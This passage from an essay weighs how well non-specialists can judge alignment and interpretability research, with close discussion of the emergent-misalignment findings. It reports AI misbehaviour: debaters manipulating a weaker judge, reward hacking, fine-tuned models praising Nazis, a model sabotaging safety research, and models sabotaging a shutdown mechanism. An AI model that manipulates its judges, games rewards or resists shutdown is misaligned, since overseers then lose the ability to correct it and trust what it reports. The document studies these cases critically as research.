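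With evidence from the AI, a majority of the workers were right on 84.5% of the difficult sentences, which raised the accuracy of the whole system to 91.3%. But in a later round, after more practice, the workers had become more accurate without help, and the evidence no longer improved their answers. They were less accurate when they saw the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence than when they had no help.

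### Help that persuades without informing

Workers who saw the AI's reasoning had more information than those who saw only the evidence, but they also had an argument for a particular conclusion. Non-specialists can find it hard to resist a good argument for a wrong answer, and warning them may not be enough. Jain and colleagues repeatedly told workers that the AI's summaries and evidence could be misleading, and many still followed the AI when it was wrong.

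Training could make this problem worse. If developers reward a model for convincing its judges, it can learn to exploit the judges' weaknesses as well as to give better answers. Carro and colleagues describe an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which training debaters with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to manipulate the judge. However, Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that training with debate led to less reward hacking than a standard method that uses AI feedback. Reward hacking is when a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted.

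Non-specialists can't rely on their own impressions to tell whether a model is informing them, since Recchia's participants became more confident in wrong answers too. An organiser could first test a model on claims with known answers, including some that it gets wrong, and compare people's accuracy with and without its help. The results for the claims it gets wrong matter most, because an average over all claims can hide the harm it does there. The organiser would need to repeat the test as the reviewers gain experience and whenever the model changes.

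## Judging alignment papers

People can know a lot about AI without being specialists in alignment. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academic researchers. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) All had taken graduate courses in machine learning or worked in the field for at least a year, but many knew little or nothing about basic alignment ideas.

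| Idea | Meaning | Had at most heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI systems that become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |

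By comparison, 2% knew this little about logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and 41% about Markov random fields, a more advanced way to model variables that depend on one another.

The safety researchers in the sample, by contrast, knew the alignment ideas better but were less familiar with machine-learning methods, especially difficult ones like Markov random fields. There were only about ten of them, mostly from one fellowship, so they may not be typical.

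Participants rated their own familiarity with terms, and someone can know a term without being able to judge a paper that uses it. Still, organisers who recruit "AI experts" to judge alignment papers may get non-specialists with strong task expertise, while those who recruit safety researchers may need someone else to check the methods.

### Choosing between two research ideas

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 researchers on topics they knew. The researchers read descriptions of pairs of methods with the same goal and predicted which method in each pair had done better on a set of benchmarks. The 45 pairs covered alignment, reasoning, agents, efficient models and long texts. Five researchers judged each pair and spent about nine minutes on it. Of the researchers, 68% had published on their topic, so most were specialists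 in the sense used here.

| Forecaster | Correct out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five researchers | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best researcher on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned AI system | 29 | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 50% on average. The 95% confidence interval for the majority is

0.489 ± 1.96 × √(0.489 × 0.511 / 45)

or about 34% to 63%. The researchers may therefore have had some skill, or shared assumptions may have made them worse than guessing. The interval for the AI system runs from 50% to 78%, so its lead of seven pairs is uncertain too.

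The best researchers' 60% is less impressive than it looks, because Wen and colleagues picked them using the same 45 pairs on which the 60% was measured. If five people guess at random on nine pairs, the best of them gets about 69% right on average. The researchers also agreed with each other only a little more than people guessing at random would. They matched their panel's majority 75% of the time, while five people guessing would match their own majority 69% of the time, since each person's vote counts towards it.

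Wen and colleagues call the 45 pairs a challenging subset, although they mention only sampling when they describe how they chose them. The AI system did score lower on them than on the full set of 1,585 pairs, where it scored 77%. Specialists might also do better on a more typical set. Only 6 to 12 of the 45 pairs were about alignment, too few to say much about that topic alone.

No laypeople took part in the experiment, so it can't show that they would do as well as specialists. Random guessing would have been as accurate as the researchers, but laypeople might not choose at random. When the more mathematical idea was the worse one, its complexity often misled the researchers, and it might mislead laypeople more.

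The AI system improved by learning from outcomes. Its base model, GPT-4.1, scored about 52% before training on 6,000 earlier pairs and 77% afterwards. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar result on different pairs. A small trained model scored 77.1%, while GPT-5, without this training, scored 61.1%. The descriptions evidently contain cues to which idea will work. Researchers rarely get this much feedback, which may be why they don't learn these cues.

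### Forecasting what training data will do

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sets a forecasting task closer to alignment research. The forecaster gets a description of a model, a set of training examples and a type of misbehaviour, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and estimates the probability that training on the examples will make the misbehaviour clearly more common. Chen and colleagues wrote over 5,000 such questions and found the answers by training the models and testing them.

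Leading AI models did poorly when they simply read the material and gave a probability. Their AUCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. Chen and colleagues then reduced each question to four numbers:

1. how often this misbehaviour emerged in earlier training runs
2. how coherently the examples push a model towards it
3. how strongly the examples push a model towards misbehaviour of any kind
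4. how often the model misbehaves in this way before training

They combined the numbers with logistic regression, which gives the probability

1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄))

where the *x* values are the four numbers and the weights *w* come from earlier runs. This formula reached an AUC of 0.80 on new datasets and on stronger models than any it had learned from. It relied almost entirely on the third number.

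When GPT-5.6 Sol received the same four numbers in its prompt, it ranked the cases nearly as well as the formula, with an AUC of 0.785. But its probabilities were poor, with a Brier score of 0.206 against the formula's 0.134 (lower is better). Answering 22% every time, the share of cases in which the misbehaviour emerged, would have scored about 0.17. As in the older comparisons of clinicians with statistical rules, the formula weighed the evidence better.

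All the forecasters in the main comparison were AI systems or statistical rules, so it provides no evidence about how well alignment researchers or laypeople would do. Also, not all four numbers are easy to get. For the second and third numbers, an AI auditor searched each dataset and wrote a report, which a model then rated. Non-specialists might be able to supply such ratings and leave the weighing to a formula, but someone would have to test this.

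The outcomes are also only a proxy for misbehaviour, because they come from multiple-choice questions. When Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to remove suspect training examples, models usually did better on these questions but showed no clear improvement in open-ended conversations.

### A result that surprised researchers

The paper that introduced emergent misalignment is a useful case because so many people have examined it. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, giving it a small amount of extra training on examples in which a user asks for code and receives code with a security flaw that the reply doesn't mention. The model then sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For instance, it praised Nazis and said that AI should enslave humans. Training on secure code had no such effect, and training on insecure code had little effect if the user in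 the examples had asked for insecure code, say for a computer security class.

Before releasing a preprint in February 2025, Owain Evans and his co-authors showed other researchers a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes Evans as saying that these researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

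Mixing the real results with others was a good precaution, because many people said after the release that they had expected the finding. One person had made a related prediction beforehand, but according to *On Emergent Misalignment*, he predicted only that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways.

In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans calls the forecasting exercise "a little survey". It covered one group of related results, so it can't show how well researchers forecast in general. Laypeople might even have predicted these results better than the researchers did, because someone who pictures an AI as a person might expect a model that learns one bad habit to behave badly in other ways. That prediction would have been correct, but the reasoning behind it is doubtful.

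### The numbers and the replications

The first of the five questions about a claim is whether the data support the stated numbers. *Nature* later published the paper with its *Peer Review File*, which contains two referees' reports and the authors' replies. Referee 2 objected that the test used only 8 main questions and 48 others that the team had fixed in advance. Misaligned answers were rarer on the 48, at about 3% or less for every model except GPT-4o. The referee also asked for exact sample sizes and confidence intervals.

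The authors replied that they wanted to show that the effect exists, and that its size depends on the model and the questions. This answer is reasonable if the models almost never give such responses before the training. A rate of 3% after training would be strong evidence of an effect if the rate before was near zero, but much weaker evidence if it was already 2%. Small sets of questions are also a poor basis for claiming that one model is more misaligned than another.

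Later work mostly supports the finding. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes three models trained on bad advice about medicine, finance and sport respectively. On 168 questions outside the subject of their training, 27%, 35% and 27% of their answers were misaligned. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), all four models, including one whose earlier training had made it better aligned, became misaligned after training on each of three datasets.

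These experiments used different training data, so they support the general claim more than the specific one about insecure code. Many of the test questions invite advice, so bad medical advice resembles them more than insecure code does.

Whether the result carries over to other models also depends on the data. Evans says insecure code causes much less misalignment in weaker models, possibly because they don't understand why the code would harm the user. Other narrow datasets do affect weaker models.

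Betley's team saw no effect when they put examples in a model's prompt instead of training on them, but this negative finding has held up less well than others. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that human raters judged 31% of a model's answers misaligned when its prompt contained demonstrations of harmful financial advice, and 26% when it contained demonstrations of harmful sports advice. When the sports advice appeared as a document instead of a demonstration, they judged 1% of answers misaligned.

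### The dispute over scoring

Later debate has mostly been about whether the measure captures emergent misalignment. In the usual method, an AI judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 on alignment and on coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers in several ways and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether scores exactly on a threshold counted. They also found misaligned answers after training on harmless but unusual data, 5.9% of the time with unpopular opinions about art and beauty and 4.5% of the time with toilet humour. A rate of 5% after training on harmful data might therefore have little to do with the harm in the data.

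Some answers that count as misaligned aren't emergent misalignment. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports training a small model on ordinary datasets and reading its answers. A model trained on fiction replied to a question about scuba diving with a rambling story, and one trained to write database queries answered users with queries. The AI judge had marked such answers as misaligned, although these models were only repeating the style of their training data. The rates of misalignment fell when the judge was told what the training data contained and what to exclude.

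One of the original authors replied in the comments that the problem matters less for showing that emergent misalignment exists than for comparing its strength between models. A careful reader can establish that it exists by finding answers that are clearly misaligned and unrelated to the training. Comparing its strength requires knowing that one model doesn't just repeat its training more often than the other.

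Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) respond to these criticisms in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* with a larger test of 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, sycophancy and discrimination. They leave out items on the subject of the training data, compare nearly every model with one trained on the same prompts but with good answers, and check whether the training made the model less capable. Across eight models and 13 datasets, they find that models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour could misbehave in very different ways.

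This test also has weaknesses. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, and Evans says that repeating the same training produces different amounts of misalignment. Three researchers supervised both this work and the critique by Gupta and colleagues, so the two are not fully independent.

Getting people to agree about individual answers is fairly easy. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, human raters had a kappa of 0.92 with one another and 0.87 with the AI judge. But agreement does not make a measure valid. DeceptionBench's makers report 97.1% agreement with humans, yet Gupta and colleagues found that 18% of its scenarios lacked the facts needed to tell whether an answer was deceptive.

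### Two referees, two verdicts

The referees disagreed most about the paper's importance. Referee 1 recommended acceptance because the result was very surprising and suggested that alignment is more fragile than people had believed. This referee also noted that some of the answers expressed pleasure in human suffering, whereas most writing on misalignment is about AI systems that harm people as a means to something else, such as their own survival. The paper had not discussed this difference.

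Referee 2 called the observations original but "of questionable significance". The referee argued that developers would be unlikely to train a real product on insecure code and that the paper had tested no defences. In the second round, Referee 2 added that an earlier paper had already found a single "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity that controls whether a model refuses harmful requests. If narrow training disrupts this pattern, it would not be surprising if the model became less safe in general.

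The authors had already run an experiment that bears on this objection. They had trained other models to comply with harmful requests, and these models behaved very differently from the ones trained on insecure code. *On Emergent Misalignment* also argues that the refusal direction gives no reason to expect a model to start praising Hitler. Referee 2 still had substantial reservations about accepting the paper.

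Later evidence has weakened the objection about practical relevance. Evans describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model much as it normally trains coding models, but included tasks on which the model could cheat. As the model learned to cheat, it developed other kinds of misbehaviour, and it tried to sabotage safety research when the researchers used it on a real codebase. Neither referee could have cited this result in the first round, so they were partly disagreeing about what later research would find.

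### Which points needed a specialist

The table lists some of the main points about the paper and the knowledge that someone would probably need to raise them.

| Point | Raised by | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| There were few test questions, and rates were lower on those fixed in advance | Referee 2 | Statistics and study design |
| The researchers should compare the AI judge with human raters | Referee 2 | Study design |
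| Words in the code, such as "exploit" and "kill", might cause the effect | Referee 2 | Some programming |
| The scoring counts fiction and database queries as misaligned | Students on a university course | Some machine learning, and patience to read the answers |
| Earlier work on refusal might explain the result | Referee 2 | The alignment literature |
| Some answers treat harm as an end in itself | Referee 1 | The alignment literature |
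| The effect might also arise in normal commercial training | Follow-up researchers | How developers train models, and access to do it |

A statistician from another field could have raised the first two points, and a programmer the third. The fourth came from a class project at Georgia Tech, where students noticed the problem by reading what the models had written. They knew how to train a model, but they didn't need long experience in alignment to find the problem.

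Only someone who knew the earlier work could raise the points about it. But once a specialist has raised such a point, a non-specialist can often follow the dispute. For example, someone who had never heard of a refusal direction could still see why it matters that models trained to comply with harmful requests behaved differently.

Specialists disagreed about how surprising the result was. The researchers in the team's survey found it highly surprising, while Referee 2, who knew about the refusal direction, thought earlier findings readily explained it. But Referee 2 had already seen the result, and explaining a known result is easier than predicting it.

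### Arguments with no outcome to check

Some alignment papers make an argument instead of reporting an experiment. A well-known example is the argument that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Nobody can yet test this on the highly capable systems it is about, so judging it is a fuzzy task, but a reader can still break that task into parts.

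Checking whether a paper's conclusion follows from its premises takes skill in reasoning more than knowledge of AI. For example, a philosopher who has never trained a model could notice that having a goal isn't enough to make an AI resist being switched off. The AI must also pursue the goal consistently, understand what switching it off would do, and have no stronger aim, such as obeying people. A reader can also check whether the author's confidence fits the number of premises. If an argument has five independent premises, each 90% likely to be true, the probability that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

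Judging whether real training produces systems that fit the argument's premises requires knowledge of AI. Specialists are also more likely to know if someone has already made or answered the argument.

An experimental result may have more than one explanation. Gupta and colleagues describe a study in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, apparently to preserve themselves. Other researchers then found that much of this behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task. Gupta and colleagues recommend that authors match their evidence to the kind of claim they make. Showing what a model does requires less evidence than showing why. A non-specialist can check whether a paper observes a behaviour and then draws a conclusion about a motive.

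For conceptual papers, agreement with specialists is an especially poor substitute for an outcome. In Field's survey, participants rated their agreement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, other academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The safety researchers may be right because they have studied the arguments. But people who find the arguments convincing are also more likely to become safety researchers, so a panel of specialists would probably favour those arguments even if they were wrong.

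Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Among participants who knew about scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Learning about the topic may change people's minds, or worried people may read more about it. Field also randomly assigned participants to read one of four short texts about AI, and their views changed little. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that unfamiliarity is the main cause of scepticism.

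### Plans for an alignment journal

Researchers publish alignment work at conferences, in journals and on online forums, and reviewers at general venues often don't know the field. The organisers of the Alignment journal, a planned journal devoted to the field, want to recruit reviewers for each paper individually instead of using a fixed pool as conferences do. Authors could suggest reviewers, but editors would usually invite at most one of those suggested. The journal would announce submissions publicly so that researchers could nominate themselves or others as reviewers.

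This would help editors find people who know the topic and want to read the paper. It could also attract authors' allies and rivals, since specialists close to a piece of work tend to have both better information and stronger biases. The plan to invite reviewers from neighbouring fields may help offset those biases.

The organisers expect to pay most reviewers between $500 and $2,000. One possible scheme starts at $100 plus $20 a page, doubles this for an excellent review, and adds $100 for each week before a four-week deadline. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered in three weeks, would earn

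$100 + 20 × $20 + $100 = $600

Editors, authors or other reviewers would judge whether a review was excellent. Reviewers would therefore have a reason to write reviews that these people like, which may not be the reviews that find the most errors.

In a later post, the Alignment journal's organisers describe the AI tools they want to use. One would suggest reviewers, including people in other fields whom the editors might not know. A bad suggestion would do little harm, because an editor could ignore it. Another would check new submissions for errors that an editor could easily confirm. The journal may also buy specialised AI reviews, at about $30 each, but would show them to reviewers only after the reviewers had submitted their own. This should keep the AI reviews from influencing their first impressions.

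The organisers cite a large trial at AAAI, a major AI conference, which gave each of 22,977 submissions one AI review without a score. Survey respondents rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, including finding technical errors, but the AI reviews were weaker at judging novelty and significance. Only 13.8% of respondents said the AI review had changed their evaluation. The survey measured opinions of the reviews rather than counting real errors, and most of the papers were not about alignment.

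The journal plans to borrow from the Unjournal's policy on reviewers' use of AI. The Unjournal encourages its evaluators to use AI for extensive checks that would be infeasible by hand, discourages them from using it for overall ratings, and requires them to disclose what they used.

The most useful feature for non-specialists may be the "reviewer abstract", in which a reviewer describes an accepted paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. An outsider could learn from it, for instance, that a paper's AI judge had never been compared with human raters, or that an earlier finding might explain the result. The organisers tried this for the proceedings of a 2025 conference and report very little conflict with authors. However, authors who dislike the wording could withdraw their paper, and editors would try hard to find a compromise first, which could soften the criticism that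 outsiders most need to read. Rejected papers would have no reviewer abstract, although their authors could still post the papers online.

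## Judging interpretability claims

Most alignment papers describe what a model does, so a patient reader can check their claims against the model's answers. A non-specialist has less to check interpretability claims against, because those claims are about what happens inside the model. The claim that something in a model "represents" deception may also combine several claims, each of which takes different knowledge to judge.

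### What "represents" can mean

A neural network processes its input as long lists of numbers, called activations. Each number is the output of one unit, and a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a sum of "features":

activations ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each *d* is a fixed pattern of activity, and each *z* is the strength of that pattern for a given input. Training keeps most of the *z* values at zero, so only a few features are active at a time. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to a single concept.

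Suppose a researcher runs 100,000 sentences through a language model and reads the 20 that activate one feature most strongly. Almost all of them describe someone lying, so the researcher labels the feature "deception". This could mean any of four things:

1. The label fits the examples the researcher read.
2. The label predicts which new sentences will activate the feature.
3. The label predicts better than labels produced the same way for a suitable control, such as a model that has learned nothing.
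4. The feature helps cause the model's behaviour, so changing it changes how the model deceives.

The label could fit the examples and still fail to predict new cases. If all 20 sentences contain the word "secretly", the feature may respond to that word and not to lies told without it. How much has to be true depends on how people want to use the feature. A company that wants to detect lies needs the label to predict new cases, while one that wants to make a model more honest by switching the feature off also needs the feature to be a cause of the model's dishonesty.

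### Labels that fit the examples

Researchers often test a unit's label by showing online workers the inputs that activate the unit most strongly and asking whether the label fits. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that this measures only recall, the share of strongly activating inputs that the label fits.

A researcher might label a unit in an image-recognition model "animals" when it responds only to dogs. Raters who are shown the images that activate the unit most will approve the label, because all of those images show animals. But if a collection has 10,000 pictures of animals and only 1,000 show dogs, the unit won't respond to 90% of the pictures the label describes. Laypeople can judge whether a label fits the examples, but if raters see only those examples, they will approve a label that is too broad, however good they are.

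The remedy is to show raters other inputs too. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimated how well labels fit across all inputs. They calculated which inputs would be most informative to show raters, which cost about a thirtieth as much as choosing inputs at random.

### Laypeople and experts predict a unit's response

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well people could predict a network's responses without labels. Participants saw example images for one part of an image-recognition network, then chose which of two new photographs would strongly activate that part. The examples were either real photographs or computer-generated images designed to produce an extreme response.

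Ten participants were familiar with this type of network, and 13 were laypeople. The researchers told the laypeople that the strongly activating images were a computer program's "favorite images". After each choice, everyone learned which answer was right.

The researchers expected the experts to do better but found no significant difference (p = 0.44). When participants saw nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating examples, they were right 91% of the time with real photographs and 72% of the time with generated images. Guessing would score 50%. With a single strongly activating photograph, they were right 73% of the time.

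The study was too small to show that experts and laypeople performed equally well. Judging by the spread of scores in the 91% condition, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the 10 experts and 13 laypeople would extend roughly 6 points either side of the observed difference. The experts knew about this type of network in general, but the task gave them little chance to use that knowledge. Laypeople can also spot a feature shared by nine photographs, such as stripes, and look for it in a tenth.

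In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) later tested participants on a harder task. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and chose the copy that would still activate the unit more strongly. Online workers were right about 60% of the time without examples and 66–67% of the time with them. Two of the researchers who had designed the task scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher.

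The small gap is weak evidence that laypeople understood the units. Always keeping the main object in the photograph visible scored 63% without any information about the unit, so the examples helped only a little. Two people are also too few to represent experts.

### Extreme examples and ordinary ones

Both experiments used inputs that produce an extreme response. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) recruited more than 1,900 online workers and tested 767 units from nine image-recognition models. Workers who were shown real photographs as examples chose correctly about 80% of the time.

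The researchers then repeated the test on two of the models with slightly less extreme photographs, taken from the 99th percentile of a unit's responses instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply when the examples were real photographs, and almost to chance when they were generated images. Some units that had been easy to predict became hard to predict. The units' responses tapered off smoothly, so the less extreme photographs didn't seem to belong to a separate group.

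A reviewer of the "deception" feature should ask which sentences the researcher used to test it. A feature that distinguishes blatant lies from weather reports may not distinguish a misleading half-truth from an honest summary, and a safety team would probably care more about detecting half-truths.

### Features in language models

Studies of language-model features have used specialists or ordinary annotators as raters, but have rarely compared the two. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), the researchers served as the human raters. They saw five short texts, four of which activated a feature, and had to pick the one that didn't. Across 56 features in a small language model, they were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They scored 78% on texts that activated the features most strongly. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did well or poorly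 on much the same features, with a correlation of 0.84 between its accuracy and theirs.

Annotators without special training have done related tasks. In *C²R* (2026), three people with high-school-level English each made 450 predictions about 30 features. Their answers matched those of an AI judge 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the resulting scores was 0.74. *SAEExplainer* (2026) had three annotators read a label and choose which of two similar texts activated the feature. It used their answers to compare ways of writing labels and did not test whether specialists would have chosen better.

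AI systems may be better raters than people. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports a small survey on image features in which an AI system was better than human users at writing labels and predicting responses, though 7 of the 16 users beat it at recognising images that did not activate a feature at all.

Interpretability researchers also disagree about feature labels. An autoencoder typically produces between 16,384 and 262,144 features, so AI models write most of the labels and usually score them too. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three researchers to check samples of labels for 16,384 features and sort the failures by cause. On features checked by more than one researcher, agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.48 to 0.66. The researchers differed mainly in how strictly they separated a well-explained feature from one with no clear pattern.

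One failure was visible only to someone who compared two features. The first responded to words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. Each label could fit its feature's examples, even though the two features divided the words arbitrarily. Kim and colleagues recruited only specialists because they thought the task required substantial knowledge of the field. A layperson could see that "state" was missing, but might not know that autoencoders often split concepts like this and so might not look for the second feature.

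Interpreting a feature can also require knowledge of another subject. If a feature responds to one type of chemical reaction, a chemist may recognise the pattern faster than an interpretability researcher.

### What a random network can score

Suppose raters use a feature's label to predict which of two inputs activates it. For a trained model, they are right 80% of the time, which looks good compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A researcher then replaces all the weights the model learned in training with random numbers. She produces new features and labels in the same way, and raters are right 75% of the time.

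Raters score 30 points above guessing on the trained model, but only 5 points above their score on a random, untrained network. Most of their success is therefore weak evidence of what the model learned. Raters can succeed on the untrained network because it still responds consistently to its input. If the word "Tuesday" always produces the same pattern of activity, an autoencoder can find a feature for "Tuesday", and the feature's label will be accurate.

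With 1,000 judgements for each network, the 95% confidence interval for the 5-point difference would run from about 1 to 9 points. But another set of random weights might give 72% or 81%, so the researcher should test several. If she tests *B* random networks and *k* of them score at least as well as the trained model, the p-value is

(k + 1) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random networks reaches the trained model's 80%, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. If two of them reach it, the p-value is 3/21, or 0.14, and the trained model's lead could easily be luck. Even a statistically significant lead may be too small to matter.

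### Saliency maps and the dead salmon

This kind of control became well known through *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision. The researchers found that some methods produced maps that did not depend on the model or its training data. They compared these methods to edge detection, which outlines the objects in an image without a trained model. Visual inspection can mislead because an outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the answer "bird".

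According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods passed both main checks, one using random weights and the other using training on random labels. Numerical measures could sometimes distinguish maps made before and after randomisation that looked very similar. A non-specialist who asks for these measurements may therefore judge better than a specialist who relies on looking at the maps.

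*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. The paper describes a similar result from a language model with random weights. When the model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, parts of its activity correlated with whether a review was positive.

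Features from autoencoders pose the same problem on a larger scale. If a researcher tests 16,384 meaningless features at the usual 5% level, about 820 will appear significant by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) argues that reading examples, scoring labels automatically and intervening on features all fail to control the share of false discoveries, and applies a statistical method designed to control it. Someone who knows genetics or brain imaging, where researchers also run thousands of tests at once, would probably notice if a paper didn't correct for the number of tests.

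### Autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment in the invented example, with an AI model in place of human raters (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*). They trained autoencoders on language models of different sizes and on versions of the same models with random weights. An AI model wrote labels for 100 features from each autoencoder, then used the labels to predict which words activated the features.

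In many settings, scores were similar for trained and random models, though the gap was wider for small models. When the researchers kept the trained model's weights but replaced the numbers representing each word with new random noise every time the word appeared, scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that labels for random models do well because the same word produces a similar response each time.

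Features from random models tended to respond to one or a few particular words, while those from the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range. A high average score therefore doesn't show that a model has learned abstract concepts, but a reader can get some evidence from the labels. A list of ideas that people can express in many ways would be more impressive than a list of single words.

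Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder. The partly randomised autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and did about as well on a test of editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). On artificial data built from 3,200 known features, three of four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

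The two experiments test different claims, so a paper could pass one control and fail the other. Using random weights in the language model shows what an analysis would find if the model had learned nothing, while using random parts in the autoencoder shows how much the autoencoder's own training adds.

Researchers also dispute which controls are fair. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a revision of the saliency test that combines several objects in one image. Some methods that had failed the original test passed this one. A non-specialist can see that a method failed a control, but may not know whether the control was appropriate.

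### Changing the model to find a cause

A feature can respond reliably to deception without affecting the model's output, much as a thermometer responds to a fever without causing it. To test whether a "deception" feature affects the output, researchers might remove it and see whether the model lies less, or strengthen it and see whether the model lies more. They should also check that the change doesn't simply make the model worse at everything.

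*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measures how often features that pass a descriptive test also pass an intervention test. The researchers linked each feature to the word that was most overrepresented as the next word when the feature was active. This descriptive test rejected all 16 meaningless features they had constructed as controls. They then removed each of the most strongly linked features and checked whether the model became worse at predicting the linked word in particular.

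Among features that passed the descriptive test and could be evaluated for causal effects, 45% had clear causal support, compared with 0.5% of control features that were active about as often. The descriptive test was therefore informative, but more than half of the features that passed it lacked clear causal support. A reviewer who checks only that a label outperforms a control could approve many unsupported causal claims.

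A feature may have a role in a model's behavior even when intervening on it has no effect. If two features can each make a model lie, removing one may change nothing because the other is enough. Non-specialists might easily miss this, although biologists know a similar problem from disabling one gene and finding that another compensates.

The result of an experiment can also depend on how researchers intervene on the model. They can set a unit's activity to zero or replace it with activity from a different input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a case in which these two methods gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. Setting activity to zero may put a model in a state it would never normally reach, while the result of replacing it depends on which other input the researcher picks. A reader needs to know a good deal about how such models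 work to decide which result to believe.

### Several explanations of one behaviour

The results of even a careful intervention may fit more than one explanation. For example, a small network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 could work in two ways. It could detect that at least one input is 1 and exclude the case where both are, or it could detect "only the first" and "only the second" separately and output 1 in either case.

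| Inputs | At least one on | Both on | Only the first on | Only the second on | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two methods always give the same output, so nobody can tell them apart by watching what the network does. Looking inside the network may not distinguish them either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines networks small enough for researchers to try every candidate explanation. The researchers found many different circuits, or groups of connected units, that each performed this task perfectly, and a single circuit also had several valid interpretations. Strict causal tests did not single out one explanation.

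Similar problems occur in larger models. In the study of neuron circuits, researchers tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pre-trained language models. Alternative explanations were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) finds that evidence from circuits can change when researchers make different but defensible choices in their analysis. It also cites a case in which two papers reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour, and a third found both partly correct.

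How much this matters depends on how the explanation will be used. If removing a feature reliably stops a model from lying in the situations where a company will use the model, the company may not need to rule out other explanations. But if the company says that it has found *the* mechanism for deception and that the model is safe without it, a second mechanism would be a serious problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report all the explanations that fit when the evidence can't distinguish between them. A non-specialist can notice that a paper never considers an alternative, but will often need a specialist to suggest a plausible one.

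### Who can judge each part

The direct comparisons cover only a small part of an interpretability claim.

| Question | Who can probably judge it | Specialists against non-specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Does the label fit the examples? | Anyone who understands the examples | Untested |
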